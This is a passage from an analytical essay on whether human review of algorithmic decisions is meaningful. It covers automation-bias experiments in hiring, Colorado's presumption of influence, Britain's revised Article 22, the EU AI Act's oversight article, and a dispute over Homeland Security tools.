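Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington ran an experiment that helps show whether the presumption is reasonable. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), they asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 kinds of job. Participants read a job description and five résumés, then chose three people to interview. Two of the applicants were white men and two were equally qualified men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. The names and memberships on the résumés implied each applicant's race.

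Participants made some choices without AI and others with recommendations that the researchers had written to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased towards one race. They chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or neutral recommendations. With biased recommendations, they favoured whichever group the recommendations favoured, up to 90% of the time.

This supports the idea that a score affects people's decisions once they have seen it. The recommendations influenced even some participants who thought they were poor or unimportant, so a recruiter's sincere statement that they ignored the score is weak evidence that they did. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit a stereotype, but much of the AI's influence remained.

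The experiment also exposes a weakness in the rebuttal. Participants had every applicant's résumé, which is substantial information other than the AI's output, and they were free to reject the recommendation. An employer could document both facts about its own recruiters and still have a process where the AI largely determined who got an interview. Professional recruiters' expertise might make a difference, since the participants were members of the public recruited online. But the list in Colorado's rules describes people who could have decided independently, and people who meet every condition on it can still follow the tool.

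The effect may be smaller in ordinary hiring. The researchers made the main applicants equally qualified, so participants had little reason to prefer one over another. A recruiter choosing between a strong and a weak candidate has more reason to resist biased advice. But biased advice is hardest to detect when candidates are closely matched. If an AI steers a recruiter towards the white applicant in 90 of 100 close calls, each person hired will be qualified, and a reviewer checking one file at a time will find nothing wrong.

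### Does agreement penalise accuracy?

Crenshaw objects that presuming a tool influenced a decision because the two agree "conflates correlation with causation". The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the tool's conclusion independently, so employers have to defend themselves more often as the tool and the reviewer become more accurate. Crenshaw adds that this gives employers less reason to have a person review decisions at all.

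A decision can match a recommendation without being caused by it. In a simplified version of the hiring experiment, people make 100 choices between two equally qualified applicants. Without AI, 50 choices would match the recommendation by chance, and with severely biased advice 90 would match. If the advice pushed nobody away from the recommended applicant, 50 of those 90 matches would have happened anyway. In the Dane County trial, about 93% of the judge's matches with the printout would have happened anyway. Colorado's law would not cover a bail decision, but the comparison shows how common such matches could be.

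The presumption is easier to defend as a rule about who must produce evidence. The employer chose the tool and holds the records, while a rejected applicant may not know a score exists. If Colorado wrongly presumes influence, the employer has to document its review or send a notice, whereas wrongly presuming independence denies the applicant the chance to have a person reconsider the decision. The statutory test also covers more than scores that change the outcome. A score that determines which résumés a recruiter reads first can alter how the recruiter decides, even if the same person would have been hired without it.

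For strong evidence, an employer could hide the score for a random half of candidates and compare how often decisions agree with the score in each group. It would need about 385 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 50% to 60%, but only about 20 to detect a rise from 50% to 90%. A large employer could therefore detect a moderate influence, while a small one could detect only a very strong one. Colorado's law applies regardless of an organisation's size, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, so many employers will have to rely on records of the review.

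### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. The new version, part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, came into force on 5 February 2026. It lets organisations make most significant decisions by machine alone if they tell people about the decision, allow them to comment on and contest it, and provide a person who can intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

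These safeguards apply when a decision involves "no meaningful human involvement". An organisation must consider, among other things, how far profiling contributed to the decision, but the act does not specify how much work a reviewer has to do. Ministers can make regulations on that point. As in California, an organisation that gives a person a meaningful role avoids the duties attached to automated decisions, so it has a reason to overstate how much its reviewers do. The complaint about the Home Office's IPIC tool depends partly on whether the Home Office describes its reviewers' work accurately.

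In the easiest cases, software logs could show that officers didn't examine the evidence. If officers accept 1,000 recommendations but open the underlying file for only 300, they can't have examined the evidence in the other 700 unless the recommendation screen displays it. But opening a file doesn't prove that an officer considered what was in it. To show that officers decide for themselves, an organisation could have them review past cases with deliberately inserted errors, or withhold the recommendation in randomly chosen cases.

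Public bodies have an older duty that applies whether or not a machine made the decision. In 1976 a British education secretary ordered the newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out its predecessor's plan to abolish selective schools. The council resisted and won in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Lord Diplock said a court must ask whether the minister asked himself the right question and took reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it.

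An official who relies on a score can fail this test even if they make up their own mind. If a tool ignores applications made in the past month, an official who knows this and rejects someone without checking for a recent application has probably not taken reasonable steps, however carefully they considered the score. The best evidence in the official's favour would be a note of what they checked and why it was enough.

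The duty does not apply to private employers or banks. Where it does apply, judges largely let officials decide how much to investigate, and generally intervene only when no reasonable official could have thought the inquiry sufficient. A claimant also has to know about the tool's gap, which is difficult when its rules are secret.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in a report of 14 September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a person is not enough for meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee said a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

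The committee's recommendations do not bind the government, but its standard is more demanding than Colorado's list because it covers the view a reviewer reaches as well as the conditions they work under. If the standard is applied strictly, few of the doctors, analysts and recruiters in the experiments would meet it when they saw the advice first. An organisation would need evidence of how its reviewers decide without the output, which most organisations do not collect.

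### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

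The act originally set August 2026 as the start date for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment agreed in 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to August 2028.

Making users aware of automation bias is a modest goal, because they may still be unable to resist it. Flawed suggestions lowered the scores of doctors in Pakistan even though the doctors had trained to question a language model's answers. A warning on the screen would show only that a developer had told users about the bias. A developer could provide better evidence by testing the system on typical users, with one group getting no advice and another getting correct advice mixed with planted errors. If users working alone catch 80% of the errors and users with the system catch 50%, the system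 makes effective oversight harder, even if the manual warns users about the bias.

The duty also falls mainly on the developer, who can't control how busy a hospital or bank will be. Users who catch 80% of errors in an unhurried test may catch far fewer when they have 40 cases to finish that day. The organisation using the system would have to provide the evidence that a person decided a particular case.

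Article 14 requires a stronger check for some remote biometric systems, such as those that match faces to a database. Two competent people must verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. Separate checking prevents one reviewer from deferring to the other, though both could still defer to the system. If each reviewer accepts one false match in five, both will accept one in 25 when their mistakes are independent, but one in five when they make the same mistakes because the two faces look alike.

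The act exempts from the high-risk category some systems in the listed areas that do not materially influence the outcome, for example because they only carry out a preparatory task. Systems that profile people are never exempt. The developer of any other system can therefore avoid Article 14's oversight requirements by showing that the system has too little influence on the outcome.

### Homeland security tools outside the high-impact class

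A similar question about classification has caused a dispute in the United States. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI. The safeguards include a written assessment of the system's effects, staff training, and a chance for affected people to appeal, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

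The Department of Homeland Security decided that several tools were not high-impact, although the policy presumes they are. Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, says the department justified this by saying that it did not fully rely on the tools' output. In the opinion article *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude argues that people cannot review an output and act on it without being influenced by it, so the department's reasoning fails.

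That claim is too broad, since the caseworkers in Douglas County saw risk scores and mostly discounted them. Influence is also a lower standard than the policy's, because an output can affect a decision without being a principal basis for it. But the department's reasoning errs in the opposite direction, because a person can review every output and still base nearly every decision on those outputs.

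Froude's best example is the surveillance tower, which scans the border and alerts agents when it detects what is probably a person. The department says that the AI "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. Once there, agents can see the people and might decide to arrest them without using the AI. The tower could therefore be a principal basis for sending agents but not for the arrest. Whether it counts as high-impact then depends on whether sending armed agents to meet someone significantly affects that person's rights or safety, and Froude thinks it does.

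The department's records could help answer part of this by showing what share of patrols began with an alert, and how often an agent looked at the image and decided to send nobody. If agents dismissed 60 alerts in 100, a person would clearly be filtering the output. The alert would look much more like a principal basis if they dismissed only two in 100, unless the system was almost always right. Neither figure would count the people the tower failed to detect, because agents had no alert to review in those cases.

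An agency that cites human review to keep a tool out of the high-impact class also avoids having to assess the tool's effects. The public then has only the agency's assurance that the review works. A fairer procedure would allow the exemption only after the agency had produced evidence that it does.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, who had worked with Chen to test how people use risk scores, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). As Crick summarises it, Green reviewed 41 policies and found that they often assume people can do things that research suggests they cannot do reliably. Such a policy can do harm by giving false reassurance. Because an agency has promised that someone will catch the mistakes, it may adopt a tool that would be unacceptable on its own. If that person misses the mistakes,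 the agency can blame them.

Much of the evidence on medicine and hiring supports the first part of this argument. Even professionals missed planted errors, and warnings and training helped only somewhat. The second part is harder to test, because it requires knowing whether an agency would have rejected the tool if the law had not allowed it to rely on a reviewer. The pattern at least appears in the homeland security dispute and in the state insurance laws that rely on a physician's signature.

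Green proposes shifting the burden of justification to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the justification. This would prevent an agency from relying on a human reviewer to make up for a tool whose purpose or accuracy it couldn't defend.

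The main reply is that poor oversight often results from poor conditions, which institutions can change. In Allegheny County, staff had the authority to disagree and information that the tool lacked, and they made up for many scores that were wrongly low. Crick argues that control depends on the whole system, including the information, time and permission that a reviewer has. On this view, a law should specify those conditions instead of giving up on human review.

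People can also be useful without catching the algorithm's errors. Crick cites *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, which distinguishes several reasons to involve a person, including justifying decisions, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. A benefits officer who rarely improves on a score may still be the only one who can hear a claimant's account and explain a refusal. In that case, a law should judge the officer by whether claimants get a hearing and an explanation, and should not count the officer's presence as protection against wrong scores.

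Green's position and the reply to it share the premise that a person's presence alone is not a safeguard. They differ over what should happen when nobody has good evidence that the review works. Green would have the agency wait, while Colorado lets an employer use the tool but requires the employer to prove afterwards that a particular review was independent. Waiting makes most sense where a wrong decision is hard to reverse, as when the state deports someone or takes a child from their home. It does more harm where the existing human decisions are bad, because people remain subject to them during the delay. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study would have done better by following the algorithm, so a court that rejected it until it had found reliable overseers would have kept the less accurate system.
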